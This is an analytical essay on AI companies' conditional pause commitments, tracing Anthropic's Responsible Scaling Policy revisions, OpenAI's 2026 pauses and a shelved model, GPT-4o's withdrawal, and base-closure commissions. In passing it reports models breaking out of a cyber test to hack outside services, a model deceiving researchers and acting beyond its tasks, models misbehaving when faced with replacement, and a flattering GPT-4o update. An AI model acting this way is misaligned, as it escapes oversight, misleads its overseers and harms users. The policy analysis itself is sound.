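A company can make its rules slow to change without making them permanent. Kydland and Prescott suggested that rules be simple, so that departures are obvious, and slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they mentioned that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years. Two years is a very long time in AI, but Corvane could promise that any loosening of its policy would take effect after six months and any tightening immediately. It could then still correct a bad rule, but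 not loosen the threshold in the week of a worrying test. However, a company can usually repeal such a clause along with the rest of its policy unless a law or contract prevents it. Someone also has to decide what counts as an emergency, and if Corvane's chief executive decides, he or she will probably count a rival's new model as one.

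## Conditional pause commitments and how Anthropic dropped its own

Corvane is fictional, but Anthropic had a similar pledge for more than two years. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times, recording what it changed and often why. This record is long enough to compare with the predictions of research on organizations.

### How an if-then commitment works

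In a conditional pause commitment, a company names a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and says what safeguards a model above that threshold needs. The company promises to delay training or release if a model reaches the threshold before those safeguards are in place.

The delay works mainly as a deadline for building safeguards. Suppose Corvane expects a model to cross its biology threshold in 12 months. If the safeguards take 9 months to build, Corvane never has to pause. If they take 15 months, it pauses for 3 months. If nobody knows how to build them, the pause has no end date. The same rule can therefore barely affect a company or stop it altogether, depending on how hard the safeguards are to build.

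Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was a basic set and ASL-3 a stricter one for more capable models. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. Anthropic later said it had hoped the rule would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and that competitors would copy it. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show governments, whose help it expected to need at the highest levels.

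### The Seoul promise and the companies' own wording

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set risk thresholds and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise had no exception based on what competitors did.

The companies' own policies were looser. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

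Google DeepMind's escape clause was broader and had no conditions like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, had the bluntest instruction, "stop development". It applied if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" is effectively an escape clause, because once a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's is no longer unique and Meta can continue without invoking an exception or announcing anything.

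By July 2026 Anthropic was promising to delay "as needed" in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

The Seoul promise could have eased the problem these clauses address. If all 16 companies had kept it, none would have paused alone. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own models, so none could be confident that the others would stop. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

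### Anthropic's rule before 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that if the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause, whatever its competitors were doing.

Williams and Freund trace an exception through the early versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. The exception had originally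 required something close to a war, but now a single careless competitor could trigger it.

Anthropic made smaller changes too. In 2024 it moved from running comprehensive tests every three months to every six, because the short interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also admitted minor lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late. But the same update also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below.

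The first serious test of the rule came in May 2025, when the ambiguous biology results led Anthropic to apply ASL-3. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause. They included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

That same month, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave the reasonable explanation that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards than to steal one. Still, a company that relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it will have trouble persuading outsiders that the timing was innocent.

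The threshold for AI research was harder to judge than the biological one. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic added that ruling this threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked, and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

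### What version 3.0 left in place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It moved stronger measures, such as security that can stop state-backed thieves, into its recommendations for the industry.

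Anthropic also dropped the escape clause, since it had few commitments left to escape. Williams and Freund write that the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The remaining part of the pause commitment is in an appendix about competitors. The appendix has three scenarios, two of which involve a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, this meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

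| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it can match them |
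| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both commitments are contingent on competitors, and they leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors, one careful and one careless, are about to have one. Neither duty to delay applies, however weak Anthropic's own safeguards are, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. A close race with at least one careless company is also the situation that worries people most.

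Uncertainty has the same effect. Anthropic is committed to a delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. A stricter rule could have required the company to delay unless it could show that its rivals were being careless.

Anthropic judges all of this itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding rests largely on the risk being small compared with what other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Outside reviewers may publish criticism but cannot order a stop. The board can amend the policy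 after consulting the trust.

### The threshold Anthropic redefined and then met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but this does not commit it to pausing. Another revision added a check by letting the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

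The company also redefined its threshold for automated research twice. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain from bigger computers and better algorithms together, a doubled year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

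In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The company wants to reserve the threshold for the start of runaway self-improvement, but admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The next risk report, which covered the company's models as of July 15, a week after the new definition took effect, showed how difficult this was. In it, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from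 figures in the unpublished version. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its share sale. Zinner noticed the change there and found no separate announcement on the company's site. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Expectations are worth counting for a good reason: by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's forecasts, some of which it had withheld from the public.

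Meeting the threshold commits the company to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and risk reports with outside review. It requires a delay only if one of the two competitor scenarios also applies. Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and postponed a training run. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, version 3.4 was still the newest.

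### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in detail the day it came out, speaking for himself rather than the company. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, and began pushing for the change the next month. By his account, he did so because he thought the rule was badly designed, not because current models had become more dangerous or because he was newly disappointed about regulation.

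Part of Karnofsky's case is the collective action problem, which Anthropic also gives as its official reason. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops and the others go on, the least careful set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky thinks the situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but can't rely on each other. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

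Karnofsky also thought the company could not meet the targets. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have the same effect as a pause. This corresponds to the case in the Corvane example where the safeguards take far longer than the model.

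Karnofsky believed this had made the rule ineffective as a deadline. The ASL-3 target was hard but reachable, and it got busy departments to cooperate on safeguards that some of them would otherwise have neglected. The ASL-4 target was so far out of reach that staff could either attempt long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect soon. He compared this to running, where someone trying to beat a personal record will probably run faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

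Karnofsky also described a grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic was still in this position on biological risk more than nine months after applying ASL-3, despite a well-funded randomized trial. People had imagined that a model would cross a single line, early enough to prevent harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Karnofsky expected a company to spend a long time in the grey zone, and he thought one that paused there would look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire.

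His last reason concerns honesty. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company and which he thought would bring little public benefit. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he said he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. He is hardly a neutral judge of those calls, but his admission of pressure is easier to believe because it went against the company's interest.

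Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but doubts that anybody could write them down reliably in advance. He also thought it better to change the rule early and on principle, because a company that dropped its pledge at the last moment would teach others to do the same. He said he did not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

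### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics reply that a promise the company can amend at will was never a commitment. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic could always revise the policy but denies that it could do so at will, because this revision took about a year of hard work. The work required made the policy somewhat harder to change, but everyone whose agreement he needed belonged to the company or its governing bodies, so no one outside could have blocked the revision.

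Others had taken the promise as binding, with some encouragement from the company's staff. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued for such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an unnamed board member also used the image of being tied to a mast to describe what the company was moving away from.

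The two complaints partly conflict, because if the policy was never a commitment, dropping it broke nothing. The stronger version of the criticism is that Anthropic spoke as though it had bound itself when it hadn't, and benefited from being believed. A researcher who took a job there because of the pledge can't get those two years back. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, except that Anthropic had always reserved, in writing, the right to change course.

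Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reacted rather negatively at first but changed their minds partway. Their main concern was that they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also doubted that a report admitting high risk while justifying release would warn people as effectively as a pause, and worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

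On closer reading, they became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional anyway. They preferred an open change to either a pledge the company would not follow or an escape clause that rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. They also valued the risk reports, particularly because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They concluded that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. For now, the company still largely evaluates itself.

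### Resistance, competition or a bad rule

The record is consistent with at least three explanations, and each accounts for something that the others leave out.

In the argument about Corvane, managers could avoid a pause either by interpreting ambiguous evidence as falling short of the trigger or by rewriting the rule. Karnofsky describes strong pressure to do the first, which resistance to contraction explains, and Anthropic did the second. The timing is suggestive too. Anthropic replaced the rule two weeks after saying that it could hardly rule out that one threshold had been met, and less than nine months before it declared another met. Williams and Freund note that the new research threshold began as the company's old test for "dramatic acceleration", the point at which the most demanding safeguards would have applied. Anthropic has since redefined it, so nobody can be sure that the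 old rule would have required a pause in November, but it might well have.

This explanation also doesn't fit parts of the record. Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change a year earlier, before ASL-3 came into force. Anthropic applied ASL-3 when it could have kept calling the evidence unclear, and it kept those safeguards in version 3.0. In November it held back models even though it had dropped its general promise to do so. An organization that simply refused to contract would probably have done none of this.

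Competition explains why Anthropic widened its escape clause and why other companies have similar ones. If pausing does far more harm when a rival is close behind, a company that cares about the outcome could reasonably refuse to promise to pause unconditionally. But this reasoning supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made, such as a promise to pause unless it had evidence of a careless rival. Anthropic instead excused itself from delaying whenever the evidence about rivals is unclear, and fear of falling behind only partly explains that choice.

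Bad design explains why the rule distorted the company's assessments even though the people who wrote it meant well. They attached a very large penalty to a judgment that nobody could make precisely, and they left the hardest safeguards undefined. Experience with other rules would suggest the same fault. But the remedy for a badly designed rule is usually a better rule. Williams and Freund suggested some that would have been a small burden, such as minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve any model above a certain capability, but Version 3.0 included neither.

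The explanations can also all be true. Competition makes a pause more harmful to the company, that harm gives managers a reason to avoid concluding that the trigger has been met, and a vague trigger lets them avoid it. The public record is too weak to establish how much each contributed, but internal records and future events could help establish this.

Anthropic's internal assessments are the most direct evidence of whether the pressure Karnofsky felt also changes people's conclusions. Researchers could test this by giving the same test results to two groups of assessors, one that believes a finding of danger will stop training and one that believes it will only lead to a report. If the first group finds the threshold met less often, the pressure does change conclusions. The November declaration is weak evidence that it does, since Anthropic had already removed most of the penalty for making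 it. But the declaration isn't conclusive, because the company was selling shares at the time and had legal reasons to disclose risks to investors.

It would also be informative if Anthropic gained a clear lead, or if all its serious rivals adopted strong safeguards. If competition was the obstacle to pausing, the company should then delay whenever its own safeguards fall short. If the obstacle was its resistance to contracting, it will tend to find that its lead is not quite significant or that the evidence about its rivals is not quite strong. A company held back only by its rivals should also lobby hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning called for, though Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation.

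Anthropic's drafts and board papers from 2025 would help test whether it dropped the commitment because the design was bad. They would support that explanation if they showed that the company looked for a workable trigger that could still stop a training run, and gave up only when each candidate failed for technical reasons. The explanation would be weaker if the company rejected every trigger that could stop a run, including those its own experts thought workable.

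## Delays, pauses and withdrawals that AI developers have carried out

Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer and canceled a release in September. Both companies were growing fast and had close rivals, so these decisions are the strongest evidence against the view that AI developers can't restrain themselves. They are weaker evidence that promises work. To show that promises work, a company would have to make a costly pause because it had promised to.

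### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before resuming it. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

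OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

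OpenAI's slowdown of the Astra release comes closest, of the cases here, to a pause forced by an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI also acted while the evidence was still uncertain. It did not confirm the Critical rating until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and a company determined to avoid a pause could have kept testing instead.

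The promise may have caused less of the slowdown than this suggests. OpenAI never completely stopped work on Astra, and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It also listed new safeguards in the same post that announced the finding, so the framework, read literally, might have required almost no pause. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI used it to secure its training systems, so it would have had good reasons to slow down that summer even without a framework.

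The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28, three weeks after the Astra finding. It released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a frontier developer. The new monitoring may eventually cost more, because it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

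When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They are therefore expected to stop when in doubt, whereas Anthropic's current policy requires no delay when there is doubt about competitors. Frequent short pauses might also get staff more used to stopping, as rehearsals would.

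OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI at least slowed down before revising its rule, whereas Anthropic had rewritten its own before having to pause under it. But outsiders can't rely on a rule for the next model if the company revises it the first time its highest threshold comes into play.

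### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (summarized in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

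In one respect this is stronger evidence of restraint than a postponed training run. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and research on escalation suggests that managers would defend that spending by releasing it. A promise the company made in May 2025, after an embarrassing update to an older model, also applied. It had said it would treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when they were hard to measure. But it set no threshold, so it could decide how much deception was too much.

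OpenAI was well placed to wait because its customers already had new products. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI gave up whatever GPT-6.1 would have earned in between, but customers waited only a month or two longer than planned for a better Astra.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

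In his November 30 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

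In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company had just set this standard for itself, and no incident prompted the delay. Its published policy did not require the delay, because neither of the competitor scenarios that would have triggered one clearly applied. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so doing nothing might have embarrassed him, but he had not promised this delay.

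Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He has said Anthropic would stop if it lost that last belief, but the company still held it when it delayed the run, so the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would do as he said. To stop for good, its leaders would have to conclude that they founded the company on a mistaken belief, and research on decline suggests that leaders find such conclusions very hard to reach.

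Anthropic also had new shareholders who might object to the delay. It had listed its shares on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Shareholder pressure had helped to undo BP's plan to produce less oil. But on the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

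If investors had expected the delay to do serious damage, the share price should have fallen. They may have thought that six weeks was too short to matter, or that better security was worth the wait. They may also have bought for unrelated reasons, since the share price of a newly listed company moves a lot. BP's investors lost patience over several years, so one good day is weak evidence of how Anthropic's investors would react to a six-month pause.

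Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would expose such a public deception. Outside evaluators could help settle such questions, and Anthropic has begun giving some of them access similar to that of its employees.

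Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed only in part. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing despite some near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### How much time the delays buy

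The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the estimate comes from the group's own modeling and assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

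Two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The rest of the time isn't lost, presumably because researchers keep improving their methods with existing models. A run that starts in January can use what they learned since November and should produce a better model than the November run would have.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial". He reasoned that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. But if the delay sets back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, the company shouldn't lose much of its lead either. Both men could be partly right if customers notice a late model more than researchers do. Otherwise, the delay either gains a useful amount of time and sets Anthropic back substantially, or does little of either.

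The 14-day wait attracted less attention, but it matters more in the group's model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. He also considers the practice valuable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers would meanwhile use the best model already available, which would be only slightly worse.

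In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) roughly estimates how much time Anthropic would gain by waiting 14 days for each new generation of models. If six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, and nothing at all happens during the waits, the company gains 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and objects that Amodei favors waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them unless competitors do the same.

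The first two sets of estimates rely on one group's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Any such model also depends on disputed assumptions about how quickly AI can automate research. Anthropic also wanted more than time. If it secures its weights before it creates a more dangerous model, thieves are less likely to steal that model, even if it arrives only slightly later than it would have otherwise.

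### Withdrawing a model that people already use

The models in the cases above had no customers yet. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for a long time, suggests that withdrawing a model is much harder once people use it.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users complained that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their false beliefs, and three days later the company began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off before the launch. The company had gone ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. This mistake led to its promise about blocking releases.

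The rollback was quick and caused almost no trouble because OpenAI had a familiar version ready to restore. OpenAI had more difficulty when it removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, as it launched GPT-5, a more capable model. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and he soon promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

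OpenAI gave that notice on January 29, 2026, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users may have expected "plenty" of notice to mean more than two weeks. The company said that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but that share was low partly because OpenAI had limited the model to subscribers. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

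Users' attachment to a model makes it hard to judge when withdrawing it is right. Several lawsuits filed in 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged users' delusions or suicides. If the allegations are true, some of the people who most wanted to keep the model may have been among those it harmed. OpenAI could tell from the protests that withdrawing the model would distress users, but not whether they would be better off afterwards.

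A company that has written instructions for one model and tested its answers must repeat much of that work when it switches to another, so AI developers announce retirements in advance. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available for the time being to software developers who had built it into their own products. Anthropic promises its business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

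That kind of notice suits an old product but not a dangerous one. Suppose Corvane discovers that a model it has sold for months can help a novice make a biological weapon. Sixty days' notice would give potential attackers 60 more days of access. Withdrawing the model immediately would break thousands of other companies' products. If Corvane had found the danger before release, nobody would have built on the model yet, so a delay would have disappointed people without disrupting their work.

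Anthropic's other commitments make retiring a model easier to reverse. In November 2025 the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Its reasons included that some users value particular models, that models might have welfare of their own, and that some models had misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept that model available to paying subscribers. These promises may be sensible for safe models, but a company that had to withdraw a dangerous model permanently might want to delete its weights.

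Most retirements aren't contractions. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, for example, it offered the same users newer and more capable models. A contraction would mean withdrawing a company's best model with nothing as good to replace it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did that in any of these cases.

### Whether a promise forced any of them

In every case the company itself made the decision, although the Hugging Face break-in and the complaints about flattery put OpenAI under public pressure.

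| | Trigger | Earlier promise | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Break-in at Hugging Face | None that clearly applied | Two weeks | Delayed research |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | To halt until it had specified safeguards | Several weeks, for part of the work | Delayed research, extra security and monitoring |
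| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behavior in tests | To block releases over such behavior, with no threshold | Never released; successor in November | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A stricter standard it had just set | None | At least six weeks | A later next model |
| Rollback of the GPT-4o update | Complaints about flattery | None | Permanent for that update | Small |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | Newer models and low use | To give plenty of notice | Permanent in ChatGPT | Unhappy users |

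In none of these cases did an earlier promise clearly make an unwilling company accept a costly pause. The limits on Astra come closest, but OpenAI also had the break-in to worry about, so nobody can tell how much it would have done because of the promise alone.

These cases show that frontier developers sometimes hold back. Companies with close rivals have delayed training and given up a planned release, and one did so days after selling shares to the public. They did this when the delay was short, they had other products to sell, and they could decide when to resume. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

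The public record may also make AI developers look more willing to pause than they are, because a company has much more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that managers refused one its safety staff had asked for. Outsiders know about the testers' doubts over the GPT-4o update only because it went wrong in public and OpenAI chose to explain why. The research on organizational decline has the opposite bias, because it mostly covers leaders who ignored warnings and failed.

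Anthropic may provide a harder test in January. If its security and alignment still fall short of the new standard, it will have to extend the delay, perhaps without knowing for how long, or decide that the standard was higher than necessary.

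## Externally triggered contraction in defence, banking and energy

OpenAI and Anthropic decided themselves to delay training and hold back models, but in defence, banking and energy, outsiders have sometimes made such decisions.

An external trigger can take several forms. An authority can order a contraction, as a bank supervisor does when it closes a failing bank. A rule can apply automatically, as with bonds that turn into shares once a bank's capital falls below a set level. Or an outside body may propose a list of cuts that the legislature has to accept or reject as a whole, which is how the United States closed more than a hundred major military bases. Regulators of power stations and mines often also require operators to pay for closure in advance.

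### Why Congress could not close a base

American presidents once closed military bases largely as they saw fit. After large closures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 requiring the Department of Defense to study and report the effects of any major closure before carrying it out. Opponents could challenge the studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004), no major base closed in the 1980s.

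*The Limits of Delegation* (Mayer 1999), a Cato Institute article, explains the deadlock over base closures as a collective dilemma. By the late 1980s most members of Congress agreed that some bases had to close. But all taxpayers shared the cost of an unneeded base, while the jobs were in one district, so members defended their own bases and supported colleagues who did the same.

The Army built Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes. By the 1980s it had shrunk to 1 percent of its original size and sat in the middle of a university campus, but Utah's members of Congress had defeated an attempt to close it. The Navy tried in 1965 to close a dairy farm it had set up after a typhoid outbreak in 1911, but Congress forbade the closure until 1998.

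Members of Congress also distrusted the Defense Department, with some reason. When Congress asked for budget cuts in 1986, the defense secretary, a Republican appointee, proposed closing three bases, each in the district of a prominent Democrat.

The defence department generally wanted to close bases but the politicians overseeing it refused, which makes this a different problem from a company that won't shrink. Within the department, though, the Army, Navy and Air Force resisted closing duplicate bases when another service would have taken over the work.

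### A list that nobody could pick apart

In 1988 Congress handed the choice to an independent commission. The rules changed somewhat between rounds. In 2005, as described in GAO's *Military Bases* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, they worked like this:

1. The defense secretary compares all bases against published criteria and proposes a list.
2. The commission reviews the list, holds public hearings and can change it.
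3. The president accepts the list or sends it back for one revision.
4. Once the president accepts it, the closures become binding unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days.
5. The department has to finish within six years.

Congress usually has to act for a proposal to take effect, but under the fourth step the list took effect unless Congress rejected it. A president who had accepted the list could veto that rejection, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

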